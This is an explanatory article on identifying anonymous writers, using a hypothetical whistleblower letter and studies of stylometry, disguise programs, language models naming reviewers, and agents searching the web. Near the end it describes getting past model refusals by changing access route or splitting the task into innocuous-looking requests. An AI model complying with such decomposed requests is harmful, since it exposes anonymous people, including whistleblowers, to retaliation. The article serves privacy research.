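The table compares a modest difference in habits with the extreme case in which nobody else would use AI.

| Regular AI users | Five times as likely as others | Others would never use AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% | 50% |
| 30 | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| 90 | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Before Bob noticed the rewriting, each of his 100 employees had a 1% chance of being the author. If 90 of them use AI at work, he learns almost nothing. If only two do, he may be tempted to accuse one of them, but each has a 50% chance only if the author is someone who uses AI at work. That assumption is hard to defend, since anyone can open a chatbot at home, and someone who never uses AI at work has an especially good reason to use it for an anonymous letter.

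Knowing which company's model produced the text could narrow the list further. Desai and colleagues had 34 models write stories, news and opinion pieces, and asked other models to name the source. Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35.1% of those from eight other developers. These models wrote from a brief, so it is less certain that Fable 5.2 could identify the company when a model has rewritten a person's letter. Even if it could, the answer would help Bob only if few of his employees used that company's models.

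Once Bob knows that a model rewrote the letter, he still has to look for what remains of Alice's style. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) reports that repeated paraphrasing by ChatGPT moved different authors' styles towards ChatGPT's own. If rewriting made all of Bob's employees sound like ChatGPT, he could no longer tell them apart by style. But several of the "authors" in that study were language models, so the result is weak evidence about a hundred people. In the tests of rewriting on student posts and Reddit comments, the style embedding LUAR could still match many texts to their authors.

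### Training the analyst on disguised texts

Afroz and colleagues saw a balance between privacy and security in their results, because an analyst could detect that a text was disguised but could not identify its author. That balance fails if the analyst can learn how each candidate's writing looks after the same disguise. Wanyue Zhai and colleagues tested this in *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*.

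One experiment used 100 posts by each of 15 bloggers, 80 for training and 20 for testing. The analyst was a random forest that used the Writeprints-Static features. The researchers ran the training posts through a disguise program, labelled the output with the real authors, and trained the random forest on it. They then tested it on disguised versions of the test posts.

A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose Anna's standardised rate of "but" is 1, Boris's is −1, and a classifier draws the boundary at 0. A program that lowers everyone's rate by 1.5 moves Anna to −0.5, so the classifier attributes her text to Boris. But the program also moves Boris to −2.5, so a classifier trained on disguised texts would draw the boundary at −1.5 and attribute Anna's text to her again. Retraining would fail if the program gave everyone the same rate, because that would erase the difference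 between Anna and Boris.

The test used two disguises, Mutant-X and the simplification program by Castro and colleagues. The table gives the share of posts that the classifier attributed correctly. Guessing would attribute 6.7% correctly.

| Analyst trained on | Undisguised posts | Simplified posts | Mutant-X posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised posts | 76.7% | 50.7% | 44.3% |
| Simplified posts | 57.3% | 68.6% | 57.3% |
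| Mutant-X posts | 72.0% | 48.5% | 75.7% |
| Both kinds of disguised post | 68.3% | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| All three kinds | 66.3% | 61.2% | 68.8% |

Mutant-X lowered attribution accuracy by 32.4 percentage points, and an analyst who knew about it recovered 31.4 of them. The simplification program lowered accuracy by 26 points, of which the analyst recovered 17.9. Zhai and colleagues suggest that simplified posts were harder to attribute because the program makes more and larger changes. The program also damaged the text more, with an average METEOR score of 0.38 compared with 0.46 for Mutant-X.

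Results varied widely between bloggers, which the averages don't show. The classifier recognised one blogger in every simplified post, even when it had trained only on undisguised writing, so the program gave that person no protection. Another blogger was hard to identify throughout, and even the best-informed analyst correctly attributed only 35% of that person's simplified posts. For a third, training on simplified posts raised the share correctly attributed from 45% to 80%. Alice cannot easily tell which of these bloggers she resembles.

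### Assuming the wrong method

An analyst who expects the wrong program does much worse. After training on simplified posts, the classifier attributed 57.3% of the Mutant-X posts correctly, still 13 points better than without any training on disguised text. After training on Mutant-X posts, it attributed 48.5% of the simplified posts correctly, slightly less than the 50.7% it managed without training on disguised text. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training on disguised texts tends to help even when the analyst expects the wrong program, but only the first of these two tests supports this. In the second, the classifier got about seven fewer posts right out of 300, so the training may have had no effect.

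Training on both programs is a reasonable compromise, but it costs some accuracy on undisguised writing. If Bob thinks that the letter is disguised with probability $q$, and that either program is equally likely, this training helps him when

$$68.3(1-q) + 66.4q > 76.7(1-q) + 47.5q$$

which is true when $q$ is above about 0.31. Below that, he would do better to train on ordinary writing. A good detector saves him from having to choose, because he can keep two classifiers and use the one that fits the letter.

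The experiment favored the analyst because the real author was always among the 15 candidates, and the analyst used the same kind of classifier that Mutant-X had queried while disguising the posts. Bob's classifier may differ from the one that Alice's copy of Mutant-X queried, and then he can't reproduce her disguise exactly. The preparation also takes a lot of computing. Bob has 13 passages from each of his 100 employees, and Mutant-X may test up to 60,000 versions of each passage, so running it on all of them could take 78 million queries.

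Similar training also worked against ParChoice and word-level noise. Zhai and colleagues note that a new program would still protect its users until analysts could get a copy. But if Alice uses a commercial language model, Bob can open an account and use the same one, though he won't know her instructions and the output varies between runs.

### Turning a paraphrase back into the original

An analyst could try to undo the disguise instead of learning to recognise disguised authors. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2024), in *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion*, treated this as a translation problem. They had language models paraphrase a large collection of texts, then trained another model to turn each paraphrase back into its original. For a new text, this model writes several possible originals, and the program keeps the one whose style differs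 most from that of the new text.

In one example, an AI-written summary of medical research mentioned "segmenting brain tumors from MRI scans". A paraphraser changed this to "separating brain tumours from MR images", and the trained model restored the original phrase exactly. The method also worked on paraphrases by models that weren't used in its training, which would help an analyst who doesn't know which model the writer used.

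Rivera Soto and colleagues trained a model to restore machine-written text that someone had paraphrased to avoid detection, so that detectors could recognise it. Ordinary human text shouldn't go through this model, so they also trained a classifier to decide which texts were paraphrases. Its F1 score was 0.94 on Reddit comments, 0.72 on film reviews and 0.67 on scientific texts. Another detector measured how much the model changed a text, since it changed unparaphrased text less. This detector did about as well as the classifier or better on film reviews, but worse on Reddit comments and scientific texts.

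Restoring human writing was much harder than restoring machine writing. A language model tends to produce predictable phrases, so another model can often recover them. People use less predictable phrases, which are likely to include the habits that would identify Alice. If she wrote "naiive" and the paraphraser corrected it, the new text would contain no sign of the mistake, so Bob's model would have no reason to restore it.

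An analyst may not need to undo the disguise to identify the author. Desai and colleagues found that frontier models, without any training on disguised examples, could still name some authors after another model had paraphrased their texts.

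## Language models that name authors from a text

Stylometry normally needs samples of each candidate's writing. Desai and colleagues instead gave language models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no candidate list, writing samples or web access, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews that had never been made public.

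### One text and no candidates

The reviews come from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where 3,342 people assessed submissions anonymously. Hal Daumé III, a co-author of the study, had been a programme chair of the conference and had access to the reviews and the reviewers' names. He ran this part himself, with approval from his university's review board, and did not share the reviews with his colleagues.

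Desai and colleagues prompted each model for a name, the observations behind it and a level of confidence. They also tried five other kinds of text. For papers, any co-author counted as a right answer. For Reddit comments, which were all at least 200 words long, only the exact username counted. The table shows each model's accuracy in per cent.

| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
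|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Private reviews by six volunteers | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Published journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |
| Papers on language processing | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Stories | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

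Anthropic released Fable 5.2 less than two months after Opus 5.5, and it matched nearly twice as many of the Reddit comments to the right username. Linking a comment to an account exposes everything else the account has posted, but someone still has to work out who owns the account.

Many analysts have a list of candidates. ICML publishes the names of its reviewers, so Desai and colleagues added those 3,672 names to the prompt for a sample of 2,000 reviews. Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 55.4% to 76.1%. The best possible score was 84.1%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the public list. Fable 5.2 therefore picked the right name about nine times in ten when the reviewer was on the list.

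### Controls against memorised answers

A model could name an author simply because its training data contained the same text with the author's name attached. Desai and colleagues guarded against this by using ICML and volunteers' reviews whose writers had never been publicly named, and other texts that went online after 22 September 2026, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 can't have trained on the newer texts, yet it named a co-author of 34.7% of the papers and the user behind 16.8% of the Reddit comments.

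The second control is weaker for Fable 5.2, which came out about ten days after the researchers finished collecting texts. Its stated knowledge cutoff is June 2026, but a cutoff usually covers only the first stage of training, and later stages can include newer text. The private reviews are therefore better evidence for Fable 5.2.

The researchers also removed direct clues such as bylines, affiliations and acknowledgements, but left in citations of the author's own work, which any attentive reader could follow up. Of the 1,559 journal reviews, 106 cited a paper by the reviewer. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of these and 17% of the rest, so about a quarter of its correct answers came from reviews that cited the reviewer's own work.

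These controls make it unlikely that the models were recalling the texts themselves. The models could still have learned about the authors from other texts by the same people, and Desai and colleagues think this is how the models identify who wrote a text.

### Familiarity with the author

AI companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't count how much of a person's writing a model has processed. As a substitute, Desai and colleagues gave a model only a name or username, asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3, and averaged two such ratings. Fable 5.2 identified none of the reviews by ICML reviewers it rated 0 and 76% of the reviews by those it rated 3.

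Reddit activity shows the same pattern without relying on a model's descriptions of itself. The first column gives the number of posts and comments a user made in the same community over an earlier twelve months.

| Posts and comments | Texts tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33.1% | 18.4% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 53.6% | 29.0% |
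| More than 500 | 165 | 68.9% | 36.0% |

Fame has a similar effect in fiction. Fable 5.2 correctly named the writer of each of the 34 stories by authors whose books had more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads. It did so for 3 of the 71 stories by authors without a Goodreads profile.

The familiarity rating predicted which Reddit accounts Opus 5.5 could identify better than the number of posts did, with an AUC of 0.89 compared with 0.78. Opus 5.5's ratings also predicted Argon's success. Argon named the writer of 53% of the stories by people familiar to Opus 5.5, and of one story in 133 by other people. A person can therefore get a rough idea of their own exposure by asking a model how familiar their username is.

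A low familiarity rating gives an account only limited protection, because the model can identify more authors when it reasons for longer. On accounts that Fable 5.2 rated slightly familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. The test included only 19 of these accounts, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Accuracy stayed near 90% at every setting for very familiar accounts. For unfamiliar accounts, it was zero until the highest setting, where it reached 8%.

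### How far to trust a confident answer

An analyst who does not know who wrote the texts has to decide which names to believe. The table shows what happens, across all the public texts, if the analyst keeps only answers with a stated confidence of at least 25%.

| Model | Right overall | Average confidence | Answers kept | Right among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 27.0% | 17.5% | 25.0% | 86.6% |
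| Opus 5.5 | 16.9% | 14.9% | 18.1% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14.8% | 22.3% | 26.7% | 52.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.9% | 13.9% | 16.0% | 52.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.4% | 42.8% | 72.0% | 7.4% |

Fable 5.2 is more useful to an analyst because it understates its confidence. The quarter of its answers that pass the threshold include about 80% of its correct ones. The rest are right only about 7% of the time, so discarding them loses little. DeepSeek's stated confidence is almost useless.

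Desai and colleagues conclude that someone who relies on the strongest model's confident answers will be right almost every time, which is too strong for the 25% threshold, where about one name in seven is wrong. They also point out that only 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence, but that is a share of all its answers, not of the confident ones. If 5% of its answers were that confident, for example, 6% of those would be wrong.

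A model can give the same answer repeatedly and still be wrong. Fable 5.2 was asked five times who wrote each of 1,240 Reddit comments. It gave the same username all five times for 404 comments, and 310 of those answers (77%) were correct.

### Who remains hard to identify

In these tests, Fable 5.2 identified 26% of the Reddit users at least once, 29% of the story writers and 22% of the journal reviewers. Accuracy was 79% in a forum for the programming language C++ but 13% in one for questions about anthropology. Desai and colleagues suggest this may be because AI companies train more heavily on programming forums.

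Senior academics are easier to identify. Opus 5.5 recognised 66% of the ordinary reviews by the two most senior volunteers, but 23% of those by the other four. Short texts are harder to attribute. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 4 of 29 stories under 500 words and 13 of 30 stories over 4,000 words.

If Alice has published little under her own name, a model probably couldn't identify her from the anonymous text alone, because the emails Bob holds are unlikely to be in any model's training data. Bob could add samples of those emails to the prompt, but the task would then be ordinary attribution. For people who have published a lot, deleting old posts doesn't help against existing models, because what a model has learned stays in its weights.

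### Separating style from content

Obfuscation is aimed at style, so it matters whether a language model recognises authors by how they write or by what they write about.

Desai and colleagues tested this on 34 recent papers that the detector Pangram had labelled as human writing. They gave Opus 5.5 either five keywords or the title and abstract, and asked for one junior and one senior researcher who worked on that problem. They told it that they were not asking who wrote the paper. When they gave it the full text, they asked for the most likely junior and senior author. Naming any co-author counted as a success.

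| Input | Papers with a co-author named | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Five keywords | 4 | 12% |
| Title and abstract | 18 | 53% |
| Full text | 26 | 76% |

Broad knowledge of who works on a topic clearly isn't enough, but the difference between 53% and 76% doesn't isolate the contribution of style. The full text also contains the methods, the datasets and the earlier papers that the authors build on, including their own, and the abstract is already a sample of their prose. The question changed along with the input, and a model asked who works on a problem may name the best-known specialist even when the abstract resembles someone else's work. The difference also amounts to only eight papers.

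A similar test on journal reviews gave a wider gap. Opus 5.5 correctly named the reviewer for 2.0% of 789 reviews when given only the title and abstract of the reviewed paper, and for 28.4% when given the review itself. Reviewers comment on other people's work, so the topic gives fewer clues about them than about the paper's authors. But a review's content also includes its writer's opinions, technical objections and favourite references. A test of style alone would have to keep these constant and change only the wording.

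The models' explanations cite both style and content. When Fable 5.2 identified Joyce Carol Oates as the author of a new story, it cited sentences that drop their subject and the story's menacing theme. On ICML reviews, its answers were more often right when the explanation mentioned earlier research or technical reasoning, and less often when it mentioned the review's layout. This suggests that content matters a good deal, but, as with the verdicts on AI prose, the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The model may also give less detailed explanations for reviewers it can't identify.

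### Rewriting the text first

Rewriting comes closer to changing only the wording. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice, telling it to make the author's style less identifiable and keep the content and meaning. They used an ordinary prompt, without the repeated selection that purpose-built rewriters use. Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name the authors, using the same attribution prompt as before. The table gives the percentage they got right, averaged over the two rewrites.

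| Texts | Opus 5.5: original | Opus 5.5: rewritten | Argon: original | Argon: rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews by six volunteers | 41.2 | 15.6 | 40.7 | 14.9 |
| Journal reviews | 20.8 | 14.8 | 23.5 | 15.2 |
| Reddit comments | 16.8 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Stories | 20.1 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 15.8 |
| Papers | 34.7 | 31.4 | 31.7 | 25.0 |

(The journal figures start higher than in the first table because they cover only about 700 of the reviews.)

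Rewriting made the private reviews more than 60% less identifiable and the Reddit comments 30% to 40% less. Opus 5.5 recognised 41 of 118 papers before rewriting and 37 after, a difference too small to show that rewriting had any effect. This would be expected if papers are identifiable mainly by their content. It is less clear why identifiability fell so much further for the private reviews than for the journal reviews. The private reviews come from only six people, whose writing habits may have been unusually easy for Argon to remove.

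Argon may have left some of the style in place and blurred some of the content, so the accuracy that remains after rewriting doesn't measure content alone. The risk could also be higher than the results for the two guessing models suggest, because Fable 5.2, which did best on all the original texts, wasn't included in this test, and neither guessing model was told that the texts had been rewritten.

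Texts written mostly by a language model were much harder to trace. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 45.4% of the journal reviews that Pangram labelled human, 23.8% of those it labelled mixed and 3.5% of those it labelled AI. However, the three groups of reviews came from different people, and reviewers who leave the work to AI may be harder to name because they are less well known. They may also contribute fewer ideas of their own, which would make them harder to identify but would not help someone who has a particular story to tell.

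### Why well-known authors stayed exposed

Rewriting did little to hide writers whom Opus 5.5 rated as very familiar. Of the 34 stories by these writers, the model named the right author for 32 before rewriting and for an average of 27.5 after.

To see how this can happen, suppose a text could be by any of a million equally likely people, so the log-odds on the true author start at −13.8. Style and content each add evidence, assumed for simplicity to be independent. The figures for this evidence are invented.

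| Author | Evidence from content | Evidence from style | Probability before rewriting | Probability after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 16 | 6 | 99.97% | 90% |
| Less well known | 9 | 6 | 77% | 0.8% |

Rewriting hides a less well-known author better than a well-known one, even when it removes the same amount of style from both. Without that style, the model can't distinguish the less well-known author from other writers. It can still recognise the well-known author from content alone, because it has learned enough about their usual subjects, opinions and plots.

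In 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, announced that he had once written a document of medium importance to Ethereum under another name, and challenged people to find it. Someone did, with the help of AI. Buterin explained that he had written the text in Chinese in 2024, translated it into English with a language model on his own computer, and corrected the translation by hand. He wrote that this disguise "only covered prose". The AI had detected his intellectual habits and his way of explaining mathematics and algorithms.

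The searchers knew they were looking for Buterin, which made their task easier than naming an unknown author. He estimated that between 200 and 2,000 Ethereum documents were at least as important as his. Still, the case shows that a text can hold many clues to its author besides function words and subject matter. A writer's choice of examples, or the order in which they explain an algorithm, can survive a complete change of language.

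Familiarity also makes people easier to impersonate. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a community, had it write two comments in that user's style, and then asked it who had written them. For 45% of the 166 accounts that it rated familiar and had recognised from real comments, it named the target as the author of at least one imitation. Since the same model wrote and judged the imitations, this doesn't show that they would fool a person or another model, but it gives analysts another reason to doubt an attribution based on style.

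### Finding people from facts

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, matched accounts mainly by content, using the facts that people reveal about themselves. They call their four steps extract, search, reason and calibrate.

In one test, a program started from a LinkedIn profile and searched for the same person among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. A language model condensed the profile and each account's comments into short biographies. The program turned these biographies into embeddings and retrieved the 100 accounts most similar to the profile. One language model then picked the most likely account, or none, and a stronger model checked that choice. Finally, the program discarded matches with a confidence below a chosen threshold.

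Raising the threshold makes the remaining matches more reliable but leaves more people unidentified. Precision is the share of the program's matches that are correct, and recall is the share of people it matches correctly, among those who have an account on the list. The table shows recall at two levels of precision for 987 profiles.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
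|---|---|---|
| Comparing 332 fixed attributes, such as cities and employers | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search by embedding | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search, then reasoning | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The reasoning step matters most when the analyst must avoid mistakes. Many people have similar biographies, and an embedding can't distinguish two database engineers in Berlin from the same engineer appearing twice. Recall at 90% precision was 68.3% with 1,000 candidates and about 13 percentage points lower with the full list, which was almost ninety times as long.

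These people were easier to find than most. Lermen and colleagues knew the right answers because the users had linked to LinkedIn from their Hacker News profiles. The researchers removed the links, but these were still users who didn't guard their identity. They acknowledge this, and in another test they split Reddit users' histories into two parts, at least a year apart, and matched one part to the other. With 10,000 candidates, they could match about a third of the users at 99% precision.

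### When most people have no match

In all of these figures, everyone the program looked for had an account on the list. In practice, many won't. If a share $\pi$ of the people have a match, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + \pi w + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $r$ is the share of those people whom the program matches correctly, $w$ the share whom it matches wrongly, and $f$ the share of people without a match for whom it still names someone. As with impostors in a chat room, false alarms dominate when $\pi$ is small.

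Lermen and colleagues calculate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their method would find at least 9% of those people at 90% precision. That requires the false-alarm rate $f$ to be about one in a million or less. They measured $f$ on 5,000 Reddit users without a match, so the lowest nonzero rate they could observe was one in 5,000, which would reduce precision to about 4%. The result therefore depends on a false-alarm rate too low for their experiment to measure, and it is weak evidence about searches in which almost nobody has a match.

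### Agents that search the web

An analyst can also hand the whole search to an agent, a language model that uses tools such as a web browser on its own. Lermen and colleagues gave an agent summaries of 338 Hacker News users, without names or links. It identified 226 of them correctly and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of one to four dollars per user.

Two studies have used language models to identify scientists from interviews about their use of AI at work, which an AI conducted and Anthropic released in partly redacted form. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) examined 24 transcripts in which scientists mentioned a publication, and matched six of them to published papers. Lermen and colleagues' agent named nine of 33 scientists correctly and two wrongly. No answer key exists for these interviews, so in both studies people judged the matches by comparing the transcripts with published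 work.

The proportion is lower when the search isn't limited to scientists who discuss their papers. *AgentDoxx* (2026) covered all 1,250 interviews, most of them with workers in other occupations, and a first pass produced a high-confidence candidate for 124. Repeated searches can lead to different people, though, especially when the interviewee's job is common. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), 53 of the same 1,250 transcripts had verifiable evidence pointing to one person or a small group, such as the co-authors on one paper. Libnanews' *IA et anonymat* (2026) reports that researchers at Northeastern University used 822 simulated interviews to measure the risk of re-identification and the limits of some protections.

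AI companies can train their models to refuse such requests, but how often a model refuses can depend on how it is accessed. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments when Desai and colleagues used it through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and for only 14 when they used the developer interface. An analyst can also hide the purpose by splitting the task into requests that don't mention identifying anyone. In one version of *AgentDoxx*, the model first infers what kind of public work someone in that profession would leave behind, then extracts matching details from the transcript, and finally searches for works that fit.

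### Why a new style doesn't stop the search

The extraction step discards most of what disguising one's style would change. If Alice replaces "but" with "though" and splits her long sentences, the summary of her letter will still list the same employer, job and complaints. In one test, Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users largely by the films they discussed and how much they liked them. Rewording the posts wouldn't change which films they discussed. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users with one film in common between their two sets of posts, and 48.1% for those with ten or more.

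Style can still play some part, since a summary may mention it and the final check sometimes uses the original posts. Lermen and colleagues didn't test their method on disguised texts, so nobody has measured how much protection a disguise would add. But they describe content as their main signal, and rewriting that preserves meaning is designed to keep that content.

Bob doesn't even need a language model to use the facts in Alice's letter. Suppose she mentions that she joined the company in a particular spring, works nights and has children. If one employee in twelve joined that spring, one in five works nights and half have children, and these facts are unrelated, the expected number of matches among his 100 employees is

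$$\frac{100}{12 \times 5 \times 2} \approx 0.8$$

so Alice is probably the only one. If she leaves out when she joined, about ten employees fit the description. If she also leaves out her children, about twenty do. She would find it harder to leave out the night shifts, because they may be what her complaint is about.
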